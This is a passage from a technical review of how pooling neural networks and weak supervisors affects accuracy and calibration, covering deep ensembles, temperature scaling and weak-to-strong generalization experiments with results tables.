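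Using agreement to set the extremizing factor is riskier with students than with people. Ungar and colleagues suggest that no extremizing may be needed when all forecasters give the same forecast, and under the partial-information model, close agreement is likewise a sign of shared evidence. Both approaches would sensibly avoid extremizing a pool of near-identical students. But students that have all learned the same systematic mistake also agree closely, and their confidence can be mistaken for knowledge. Their pool is already overconfident, and applying the tournament factors of 1.5 to 4 would make it more so.

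## Experiments on deep ensembles

Neural networks trained on the same labels resemble weakly supervised students more closely than human forecasters do. Researchers have pooled such networks for years, mostly to classify images, and have measured calibration before and after. Early studies found that averaging improved calibration, but later studies found that averaging can also worsen it. The main reason for the difference is how confident the networks were before pooling.

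A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give each network its own random starting weights.
2. Train each one on the same labelled examples, in a different random order.
3. For a new example, convert each network's raw outputs (its logits, one per class) into probabilities that sum to one. The conversion, called the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.
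4. Average the networks' probabilities for each class and pick the class with the highest average.

A deep ensemble's last step is to average its networks' predicted probabilities with equal weights, which is called a linear pool. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025), the networks differ mainly because of their random starting weights, and less because of the order of the examples. Training each network on a different random sample of the data, as random forests do with trees, often makes a deep ensemble worse because having less data harms deep networks more than trees.

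### Why averaging first seemed to improve calibration

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks tend to become overconfident during training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles the same year. By 2019, the accepted view was that averaging networks' probabilities improved accuracy and calibration.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trace this view to the networks that the early studies used. They derive the identity from the theory of pooling, O(pool) = average O − 2V, and point out that lowering confidence improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. They then produce both results with the same networks. The networks learned from the full CIFAR-100 dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. A single network classified 70.8% of test images correctly, and the pool classified 78.4%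 correctly. The Brier scores here sum the squared differences over all 100 classes.

| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 0.098 | 0.411 | 1.17 |
| Pool of these networks | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each corrected by temperature scaling | 0.021 | 0.396 | 1.07 |
| Pool of the corrected networks | 0.132 | 0.331 | 0.86 |
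| Pool of the uncorrected networks, then temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.303 | 0.77 |

Averaging improved the calibration of the uncorrected networks and badly damaged that of the corrected ones. The difference between a pool's Brier score and its members' average is the disagreement V, which was 0.103 for the uncorrected networks and 0.065 for the corrected ones. Averaging lowered the overconfidence O by twice V, or 0.206 for the uncorrected networks and 0.130 for the corrected ones. Because the corrected networks were not overconfident to begin with, even the smaller drop made their pool underconfident.

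*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from accuracy. Each network gives its top class at least as much probability as it gives the class that the pool picks, so the pool's average confidence can't be higher than the members' average. If the members' confidence matches their accuracy, a more accurate pool must be underconfident. The corrected networks above were 70.8% accurate, so their average confidence was about 71%. Their pool was 78.4% accurate, and this gain alone makes it about 7 points underconfident. The calibration error of 0.132 suggests that averaging also lowered the confidence by another 6 points or so.

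By the same reasoning, the improvement in the first two rows was probably an overcorrection, from overconfidence to underconfidence. The uncorrected networks were overconfident by about 10 points, so their average confidence was about 81%. Their pool's confidence can't have been higher than that, and its accuracy was 78.4%, so it was overconfident by at most 2 or 3 points overall. Most of its calibration error of 0.059 must then be underconfidence. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's remark that the best temperature for a pool was below 1 in all their experiments, since a temperature below 1 makes probabilities more extreme. Early studies that reported only a smaller calibration error could easily have missed this change.

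Wu and Gales prove that averaging preserves a weak form of calibration. If each model's average predicted probability for every class equals that class's base rate, the pool's average does too.

### Small training sets and blended images

Most of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments used pools of 30 networks and few labelled images. They trained the networks with mixup, a form of data augmentation that makes extra training examples by blending two images and their labels. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A network trained on many such labels rarely learns to be nearly certain and tends to be underconfident on ordinary images.

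| Dataset and number of labelled images | Accuracy, single network and pool | Calibration error, single network | Calibration error, pool | Calibration error, pool after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 66%, 71% | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 47%, 55% | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 |
| Retina photographs (5,000) | 61%, 64% | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Imagenette photographs (1,000) | 79%, 81% | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
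| MNIST digits (500) | 89%, 91% | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 |

Averaging raised both accuracy and calibration error on all five datasets. The Brier score also improved on all five, so someone who looked only at that score would not have noticed the loss of calibration. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.464 for a single network to 0.431 for the pool, and to 0.417 after temperature scaling.

Most of the increase in calibration error comes from the first few members. On CIFAR-10 the error was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for a pool of 4, 0.134 for 8 and 0.139 for 15. Theory predicts this pattern, since a pool of four already has three quarters of the disagreement of a very large pool.

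Averaging can also worsen calibration when the predictions all come from one training run. Rahaman and Thiery tested two methods that produce predictions this way, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, which take less compute than training separate networks. They trained with mixup on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and averaged 20 predictions. Calibration error rose in all four cases, most of all for dropout on CIFAR-100, where it went from 0.049 to 0.091.

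*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports the same compounding of underconfidence. Ensembles and augmentation each improved calibration when used alone, but combining them gave better accuracy and worse calibration. Both techniques lower confidence, and together they lowered it too far. The researchers' proposed correction gave better accuracy and calibration than either technique alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

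Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, seem to contradict this. They augmented the data differently for each member and got better calibration, but they also had to mix in some unaltered images to avoid miscalibration on ordinary test data. Different augmentations should increase V, which helps only as long as the members are overconfident enough. So both results can be right, and we can't safely assume that ensembles improve calibration or that augmentation harms ensembles without knowing the members' O.

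### Calibrating before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct a pool's confidence, but researchers have applied it in three different ways:

- **One temperature per member.** Fit a temperature to each network's own predictions, then average the corrected probabilities.
- **One shared temperature.** Apply the same temperature to every network before averaging, and choose the value that gives the best average.
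- **Temperature after pooling.** Average first, then fit one temperature to the result.

Calibrating each member separately causes the problem shown in the fourth row of the CIFAR-100 table above. A shared temperature avoids it because it is fitted with the averaging taken into account. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best shared temperature left every member slightly overconfident, and averaging corrected this. Temperature scaling after pooling worked about as well and is simpler.

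The methods also differ in whether they can change the pool's prediction. Suppose three students give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Their average is 0.53, so the pool predicts "yes". A shared temperature of 0.5 doubles each student's log-odds and turns the three probabilities into 0.99, 0.31 and 0.16. Their average is 0.48, so the pool now predicts "no". Applying the same temperature after pooling moves 0.53 to 0.57, which is still a "yes". Separate temperatures can also change the prediction. Only scaling after pooling is certain to preserve accuracy, though in practice the other methods change it very little.

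Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the first two methods on four kinds of data. The table shows the calibration error of the pool when they set aside 5% of the training data to fit temperatures.

| Task | Members | No scaling | One temperature per member | One shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Chemical compounds (NCI1) | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
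| Forest types (Covertype) | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles (AG News) | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Calibrating the members separately made the pool worse than no scaling on three of the four tasks. The shared temperature clearly helped on the photographs, made almost no difference on two tasks, and made the pool worse on the chemical compounds. In a smaller comparison, scaling after pooling gave nearly the same log loss and calibration error as the shared temperature. Temperature scaling helped much less here than in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, largely because these pools were already fairly well calibrated.

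Wu and Gales had earlier tested pools of ten networks on CIFAR-100, setting aside 5,000 images for calibration. They used four network designs, from the small, old-fashioned LeNet to the much larger Wide ResNet.

| Design | No scaling | Separate temperatures before averaging | One temperature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
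| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Separate temperatures did almost as well as a single one here, which seems inconsistent with the harm that Fredsgaard and Schmidt found. The results probably differ because Wu and Gales chose the separate temperatures to calibrate the pool, whereas Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose them to calibrate each member. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members individually, the pool was underconfident for all the designs they plotted. If this explanation is right, what the temperatures are chosen to calibrate matters more than whether they are applied before or after averaging.

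Wu and Gales also averaged the four calibrated pools, each of a different design, using weights fitted to validation data. The result was slightly more accurate than the best of the four (83.75% against 83.45%), but its calibration error was 0.022, and applying a further temperature lowered it to 0.012. Each round of averaging needs its own correction, and the same would be true when averaging several pools of students.

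### How many true labels a temperature needs

A temperature is a single number, so a small set of true labels may be enough to fit it. For CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery used just 50 labelled images, which reduced the pool's calibration error from 0.139 to 0.049 on average. The standard deviation across different sets of 50 was 0.029, so some sets gave a much smaller improvement. They also tried to fit the temperature to the training images, but this did not work, even with various kinds of augmentation.

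Fifty labels can also be far too few. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted a shared temperature to 50 CIFAR-10 images, the pool's average log loss rose from 0.13 to 0.54, and with 100 images it rose to 1.05. With 250 images the problem disappeared. Their pool was right on 96% of images, so a set of 50 contains no mistakes about one time in eight. On such a set, making the probabilities more extreme always lowers the log loss, so the fitting can drive the temperature towards zero. One or two such runs are enough to raise the average log loss, which would explain the high values. Rahaman and Thiery's pool was right on only 71% of images, so their sets of 50 contained about 15 mistakes each.

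The number of mistakes in the sample is therefore what matters. Students that are right about 80% of the time would make about 10 mistakes in 50 questions, which should be enough to prevent this kind of failure, though the fitted temperature would still be imprecise.

In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) found averaging more reliable than temperature scaling. They used seven datasets of computer simulations. In three, the networks predicted whether a column would stay stable under compression; in another three, they predicted whether a column would buckle to the left or the right; and in the last, they predicted which points of a material would crack. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and set aside 1,000 examples for calibration.

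Averaging lowered both the error rate and the calibration error on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling had mixed results, whether the researchers applied it to single networks, before averaging, or after averaging. Scaling before averaging did a lot of harm on the crack data, and the researchers suggest this was because the data were imbalanced, with only 2.9% of points cracked. They also trained the crack networks on a loss that rewards overlap between predicted and actual cracks, rather than on log loss. This may have made the networks' probabilities hard to correct with a single number.

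These results fit the identity if the single networks were overconfident by roughly the amount that averaging removes. On the column-stability data, larger training sets improved both the accuracy and the calibration of the pools, and Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that extra examples may be more useful for training than for fitting a temperature. Using them for training is less attractive with weak supervision, where a few dozen true labels would add little to thousands of weak ones but could correct the pool's confidence.

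### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Some ensembles average the networks' logits and apply the softmax afterwards. A logit is the log of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every class, so averaging logits gives the logarithmic pool. As with extremizing, a shared temperature has the same effect whether it is applied before or after averaging, so it can't change the predicted class. In the example above, the three students' logarithmic pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.58, and doubling the log-odds at either stage raises it to 0.65. Giving each network its own temperature can still change the class, because the temperatures act as unequal weights.

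When all the members lean the same way on a yes-or-no question, averaging their logits never gives a less confident answer than averaging their probabilities. Averaging logits should then cause less underconfidence when the members are calibrated, but also remove less overconfidence when they aren't. Fredsgaard and Schmidt average probabilities because that is more common, and most of the other experiments in this section did the same. Rahaman and Thiery also tried medians and trimmed means but found no consistent gain. These experiments show how averaging probabilities affects calibration, but not whether averaging logits would have done better.

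### Training the members for the pool

If averaging removes overconfidence, it may be better to leave the individual networks somewhat overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this by choosing training settings based on the pool's performance on held-out data rather than a single network's.

The clearest gain came from changing the early stopping rule. Normally, each network stops training when its own held-out log loss stops improving. Here, all the networks instead trained until the pool's log loss stopped improving, which took longer. This generally made the individual networks worse calibrated, but it lowered the pool's error rate and log loss on all four tasks. The pool's calibration improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further improvement.

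Weight decay limits overfitting by penalizing large weights, and on three of the four tasks the best penalty for the pool was smaller than the best one for a single network. On CIFAR-10, the smaller penalty lowered the pool's calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006, while the single networks' error rose slightly. On the forest data, it raised the pool's calibration error from 0.001 to 0.004. Without a penalty, the news classifiers had an average calibration error of 0.103 and their pool had an error of 0.029, so averaging can make up for a lot of overfitting.

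Averaging can improve calibration only if the members differ. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tested BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer parameters than separate networks because its four members share most of their weights and differ only in small sets of multipliers. When all the multipliers started close to 1, the members hardly disagreed, and the pool had a calibration error of 0.058. When the multipliers started at random as +1 or −1, disagreement was about 15 times as large and the calibration error was 0.020, close to the 0.014 of four independent networks. Near-identical students would presumably behave like the first pool.

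With weak labels, training for longer also risks copying more of the supervisor's mistakes, which averaging can't undo.

### When test data differ from training data

A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for unfamiliar data. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks became more overconfident on images less similar to their training images. Yet temperature scaling still worked when they added random noise to the test images. On the noisy images, the calibration error was 0.066 for single networks, 0.151 for the pool, and 0.017 for the pool with temperature scaling. The noise lowered the pool's accuracy only from about 71% to 65%, so this was a fairly mild test.

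McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied a larger and more gradual change. They trained networks on simulations of the Earth's climate to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, its cold counterpart. Each network took three months of ocean and wind data as input and gave probabilities for four equally common states of the Pacific in each of the next 24 months. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks, one on the simulated years 1850–1949, one on 1850–2024 and one on 1850–2098.

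On test simulations of 1850–1949, each pool had a higher accuracy, averaged over all forecast months, than any of its 100 members, but a worse calibration error than almost all of them. The members were already well calibrated, so averaging made the pools underconfident, mainly in forecasts for the next few months. For the first three months, the best single network had a better log loss and Brier score than the pool, although it was less accurate. Fitting a separate temperature for each forecast month after pooling corrected both problems. Accuracy and the other scores stopped improving at about 10 to 20 members, so ensemble size was not limiting performance.

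The researchers then tested the ensembles on later simulated years, in which global warming changes how the Pacific varies. From about 2040, the members' log loss got worse and their disagreement increased, especially in the two ensembles that had not been trained on those years. The members' predicted uncertainty was a poor indicator of this decline, because it fell slightly as accuracy fell in forecasts more than about ten months ahead. Disagreement, which can be measured without knowing the outcomes, rose at all forecast ranges.

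Averaging partly adapts to such a change. As the members become overconfident, V also grows, and averaging lowers confidence more. A fixed temperature below 1 works against this, because it keeps sharpening the pool by an amount that was right only for the earlier period. McAfee and Barnes report calibration error only for 1850–1949, so their results don't show which effect is larger. Anyone who uses a temperature on new kinds of question should at least check whether V has risen since the temperature was fitted.

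Even here, disagreement among the models is a limited warning of errors. It rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific was in, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña conditions. Disagreement also can't reveal a change in the correct outputs if the inputs look the same.

### Correct labels and different starting weights

Almost all the labels in these experiments are correct. In the mechanics and El Niño studies, they come from the same simulations whose outcomes the networks predict, so no separate supervisor can introduce mistakes. The networks' errors come mostly from limited data and chance differences in training, and averaging raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points because much of that error differed from one network to the next. With a weak supervisor, the networks would share more of their error, and held-out labels from the same source would no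 longer be a fair basis for fitting a temperature.

Students may also differ less from one another than the members of a deep ensemble. The networks in these studies mostly began from different random weights, which caused most of their differences. Students fine-tuned from one pretrained model begin with nearly the same weights and differ mainly in the order of their training examples and in any newly added output layer. Their V is probably smaller, so averaging them should improve accuracy less and change confidence less.

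## Experiments that combine several weak supervisors

In experiments with weak labels, researchers have mostly combined the labels of several supervisors and trained one student on the result. That student is usually more accurate than one trained on a single supervisor's labels, by up to about three percentage points. These studies concentrate on accuracy, so it is mostly unknown whether the student's probabilities are also better calibrated.

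### Boosting supervisors token by token

*EnsemW2S* adapts boosting, an older method that trains models one after another and makes each concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Here the examples are tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model produces one at a time. All the supervisors learn from the same questions with true answers. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Give every token in the true answers the same weight, and measure the pretrained model's error rate on them, ε₀.
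2. Draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, and fine-tune a new supervisor to predict only those tokens, with the rest of the text as context.
3. Measure the supervisor's error rate ε, counting each token by its weight. If ε is not below ε₀, stop.
4. Give the supervisor a weight in the pool of a = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)).
5. Multiply the weight of every token it got wrong by exp(a), rescale all the weights to sum to one, and return to step 2. The researchers trained at most five supervisors.
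6. To label a new question, take the weighted linear pool of the supervisors' probabilities for the next token, draw a token from it, and repeat until the answer is complete. If the question is multiple-choice, use the option closest to this answer.
7. Train the student on these labels.

Suppose the pretrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong and the first supervisor gets 30% wrong. The first supervisor's weight a is 1.25, and each token it missed becomes 3.5 times as heavy. The missed tokens then carry 60% of the total weight, and the formula always makes this share equal to ε₀. A second supervisor with exactly the same mistakes would therefore have an error rate of 60%, and step 3 would reject it. If its error rate is 45% instead, its weight is 0.61, and the pool weights the first and second supervisors 67% and 33%. Boosting forces the supervisors to differ, which a change of random seed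 doesn't guarantee.

In the main experiments, the supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters and the student was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. The questions came from ARC (school science), Quartz (how one quantity affects another) and Math-mc (mathematics). The supervisors trained on the correct answers to half of each dataset, then labelled the other half.

| Accuracy (%) | ARC | Quartz | Math-mc |
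|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54.02 | 81.25 | 61.74 |
| Pool of supervisors | 57.04 | 85.20 | 64.00 |
| Student of one supervisor | 56.74 | 84.95 | 62.90 |
| Student of the pool | 58.70 | 88.10 | 65.00 |
| Student-sized model, true half only | 56.04 | 83.47 | 62.90 |
| Ceiling | 59.39 | 88.78 | 65.87 |

The 2025 preprint of *EnsemW2S* and its 2026 conference version both report that pooling raised the supervisors' accuracy by up to 4.0 points and the student's by up to 3.2.

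This setup is easier for the student than the standard weak-to-strong one, because the student also trained on the half of the data with true answers. Compared with a model of the same size trained only on that half, the student gained 0.7 points on ARC, 1.5 on Quartz and none on Math-mc when one supervisor's labels were added. With the pool's labels, it gained 2.7, 4.6 and 2.1 points respectively. The method also needs labelled validation data to choose the number of supervisors.

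The researchers then trained supervisors on easy questions and had them label hard ones. Pooling improved the supervisors by 2.8 points on ARC and 1.0 on Quartz, and the students by 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on Quartz. The conference version's results for hard mathematics questions are unreliable because it lists a single supervisor's accuracy as 33% in one table and 50% in another.

An appendix tests whether averaging more supervisors with equal weights is enough to produce the gains in the table. On the random split, an equally weighted pool of five 3-billion-parameter supervisors was less accurate than a single one, by 1.3 points on ARC, 5.2 on Quartz and 5.4 on Math-mc. With 1.5-billion-parameter supervisors, the pool was more accurate by at most 1 point. So averaging alone did not produce the gains. They may have come from the weights or from stopping before the later supervisors became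 too poor. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because the equally weighted pool always had five members. Averaging logits instead of probabilities brought no improvement either.

Boosted supervisors can deteriorate quickly. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) boosted the smallest GPT-2 model in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, an early follow-up to Burns and colleagues. They used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. With AdaBoost, the standard form of boosting, the first three supervisors were 68.5%, 63.8% and 52% accurate, so the third was barely better than guessing. Their pool reached 68.6%, and none of the three students trained on its labels improved.

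*EnsemW2S* includes a similar test, using AdaBoost with GPT-2 models on SciQ, and reports an average improvement of 6.5% on randomly split data. In one pairing, the student beat the ceiling. No one has reconciled the two studies, so the gain to expect from boosting is uncertain.

### Better labels and better students

Sang and colleagues had more success with bagging, which trains each supervisor on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the same true labels.

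| Supervision | Supervisors' accuracy | GPT-2 medium student | GPT-2 large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT-2 small | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 GPT-2 medium | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |

Pooling 17 small supervisors made the labels 2.8 points more accurate, but the students gained only 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points, with the largest student gaining the least. The test set had 2,000 examples, so each figure has a standard error of about one point, and the downward trend could be due to chance.

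Sang and colleagues also pooled 13 classifiers that read different layers of GPT-2 medium. The pooled labels were slightly more accurate than those from the seven bagged models (71.9% against 71.4%), yet both students trained on them did slightly worse. This difference is too small to mean much on its own, but it is consistent with Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its value for the student.

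Some of the smaller-scale results in *EnsemW2S* show the opposite: the student improves but the labels barely do. The researchers tried 15 pairings of models from the Pythia family on Quartz and repeated each three times. In the nine pairings with the smallest supervisors, the labels were no better than guesses. In the other six, the pool's labels were on average only 0.1 points more accurate than a single supervisor's, but the students gained 1.8 points. Perhaps boosting made the remaining mistakes less regular and so harder for a student to copy, but the researchers did not test this. With supervisors of 410 million parameters, the gain rose from 0.2 points for the smallest student to 3.3 for the largest.

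### Supervisors with different pretraining

Supervisors built from different pretrained models should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses five, each with about a billion parameters: GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama. They trained on 5,000 SciQ examples with true labels, then labelled another 5,000 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%, and the ceiling was 89.8%.

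The study compares three ways of pooling the labels. The simplest averages the student's losses against each supervisor's label. Another, FlyingSquid, estimates each supervisor's accuracy without true labels, based on how the supervisors' labels agree, and produces one soft label.

In the third method, the Bayesian one, the student outputs a positive number for each class instead of a probability. Outputs of 8 and 2 give the first class a probability of 0.8, as do 80 and 20, but the larger total represents more evidence. The main part of the loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same as in ordinary training on averaged soft labels. The method adds a penalty on evidence for the classes that a label counts as wrong.

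The study ran each method with and without the confidence term that Burns and colleagues introduced. This term trains the student partly on its own current answers, and the term's influence grows during training.

| Student's accuracy on SciQ | Without confidence term | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, average of five students | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| One supervisor, best of five students | 83.2% | 84.3% |
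| Five supervisors, averaged losses | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the confidence term, pooling five supervisors did no better than using the best one. Pooling is still useful to someone without true labels, who can't tell which supervisor is best and could expect only the average of 80.9% from picking one. With the term, the Bayesian method beat the best single-supervisor student by 2.3 points, and simple averaging beat that student by 1.0 point. The Bayesian advantage therefore appeared only when the student also trained on its own answers.

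On CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, three of the supervisors were only 64% to 65% accurate. With the confidence term, the best single-supervisor student reached 73.1%, FlyingSquid 70.6% and the Bayesian method 76.0%. Simple averaging, like FlyingSquid, did worse than the best single-supervisor student.

The SciQ supervisors agreed with each other on about 75% of questions. Two supervisors that are each right 71% of the time would agree on only 59% of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement of 75% implies a correlation of about 0.4 between their mistakes, so the supervisors shared a good deal of error despite their different pretraining. The researchers, however, took the 75% agreement as evidence that the supervisors' mistakes complement each other.

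The study's other task was to extract details, such as the time of a meeting, from commands to a home assistant. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for inexact answers. The best student trained by a single supervisor scored 0.702. Averaging the losses from five supervisors raised this to 0.716, and the Bayesian method with the confidence term reached 0.721. When the supervisors instead jointly chose each label from a list of candidate answers, one bad supervisor did more harm than it did under averaging. The student scored only 0.671 with all five supervisors, but 0.711 without TinyLlama, which seems to have been poor at ranking candidates.

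A supervisor can also be reliable on familiar questions but poor on new kinds. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often do worse than their supervisors when the data shift. Their method, RAVEN, learns the weights on the supervisors together with the student's parameters. In tests on image classification, text classification and preference data, it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on shifted data and matched or beat them on familiar data.

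RAVEN gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Li and Cai's worst cases show that such weights aren't guaranteed to be best for the student, but RAVEN's success suggests that real supervisors are often easier to tell apart than those in the worst cases.

### The student as an average of possible supervisors

Xu and colleagues explain how a student could benefit from averaging even if it has only one supervisor. A different sample of training data or another random seed would have produced a supervisor that gave somewhat different labels. Given the finished student, some of these possible supervisors are more likely than others to have taught it. Xu and colleagues average the possible supervisors' predictions, weighting each by how likely that supervisor is, and ask how close the student comes to this average.

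For squared error, they prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 × D(student, truth) × D(student, average)

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and its supervisor's, and D is the root-mean-square distance between two sets of predictions. All the terms are averages over questions, possible supervisors and students. If the student matches the average exactly, the last term is zero and the two sides are equal.

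Suppose three supervisors are equally likely to have supplied a student's labels, and they give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 when the correct probability is 0.8. Their mean squared error is 0.037. A student that predicts 0.7, their average, has a squared error of 0.010, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three predictions. Averaging the supervisors' predictions directly reduces the error by the same amount, but this student needs labels from only one supervisor.

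The theorem doesn't explain why a student should come close to the average, but Xu and colleagues show that it can in a case of ridge regression with a very large student. The student's gain then approaches B(1 − g), where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's coefficients and g is the number of weak labels divided by the number of coefficients. With 60% as many weak labels as coefficients, the gain approaches 0.4B.

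However, the supervisor's coefficients in this example are almost entirely noise. The student gains by predicting close to zero wherever the labels give it no information, so fewer labels mean a larger gain. The example shows the mechanism is possible, but it's a poor guide to how much a language model would gain from it.

For log loss, the relevant average is the logarithmic pool of the possible supervisors. If a student matches this pool, the expected gain is the average KL divergence from the pool to the supervisors. Ordinary training on several supervisors' labels moves the student towards their linear pool instead, so training on the logarithmic pool requires computing it first.

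Xu and colleagues combined several weak supervisors to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on separate subsets of the data, pooled the copies' probabilities logarithmically, and trained students on the result. GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. They ran a similar experiment on the sentiment of Twitter messages.

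On the reviews, pooled supervision consistently gave the students a lower test loss than a single supervisor. To see why, Xu and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The bias is the log loss of the logarithmic pool of all the students, and the variance is the average KL divergence from that pool to the individual students. Pooled supervision lowered the loss mainly by reducing the variance, although the bias was a much larger part of the loss. Larger students had less bias and benefited less from pooled supervision.

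### Extra labels, compute and model size

Some of Xu and colleagues' improvement may come from extra true labels. Each supervisor of the Amazon students trained on a separate set of 5,000 labeled reviews, so a pool of five uses 25,000 labels. A single supervisor trained on all 25,000 reviews would have been a fairer comparison, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

In the other experiments on pooled labels, the supervisors shared one set of true labels, so extra labels can't explain much of the gain. Those pools did use more compute, since training five supervisors takes about five times as much as training one, and *EnsemW2S* must also run every supervisor for each token of each label. Its equally weighted pool of five shows that extra compute doesn't guarantee an improvement. The supervisors from five model families also have the advantage that together they have learned from more pretraining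 text than any one of them.

A single larger supervisor may be a better use of the same resources. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, one GPT-2 medium produced slightly more accurate labels than 17 GPT-2 small models, which together have about six times as many parameters. Students trained on the GPT-2 medium's labels also did better than students trained on the small models' combined labels, by 2.9 points for GPT-2 large and 4.8 points for GPT-2 XL.

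In *EnsemW2S*, however, a pool of 3-billion-parameter supervisors beat a single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same true labels by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Five such supervisors would have about twice as many parameters as the single model. Pooling is most attractive when no stronger supervisor is available.

### Pooling the students instead

Someone with five supervisors could also train one student on each supervisor's labels and pool the students. The Bayesian study trained such students but scored them only individually. Xu and colleagues' decomposition provides indirect evidence about pooling them, because its bias term is the log loss of a pool of students who each had their own supervisor. Pooling those students would remove all of the variance, while pooled supervision removed part of it and changed the bias less. Pooling the students should therefore work about as well as pooling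 the supervisors, but every student would have to answer every new question.

Averaging would help less if the students all had the same supervisor, because they would share its chance errors. In this experiment, the supervisors made different chance errors, but most of the loss was still bias.

The two designs also affect calibration at different stages. The identity for the Brier score also applies to labels, so a linear pool of the supervisors' soft labels is less confident than the supervisors. A student trained on these labels learns this lower confidence, though fine-tuning may then push its probabilities back towards 0 and 1. The multiple-choice labels in *EnsemW2S* are hard, so a label that the supervisors barely agreed on looks the same as a unanimous one.

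The experiments don't provide the measurements needed to tell which effect is larger. *EnsemW2S*, the Bayesian study and Sang and colleagues' ensemble experiments report accuracy or F1 but not calibration error, even though the Bayesian penalty is partly meant to calibrate the student's uncertainty. Xu and colleagues report log loss, which on its own doesn't show whether calibration improved.

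## Students trained on the same imperfect labels

Experiments on single students show how many of a supervisor's mistakes a student copies, and pooling similar students would leave most of the copied mistakes in place. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains several students separately on one weak supervisor's labels and compares the pool's accuracy and calibration with those of the individual students. The best substitutes are studies that pool reward models, which learn from one set of preference labels to score a chatbot's replies.

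### How much a single student gains

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest using about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were solving chess puzzles, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred, and answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 standard language datasets.

| Task | Performance gap recovered by plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
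|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | From about 0 with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls | A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little | Extra training on the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences |

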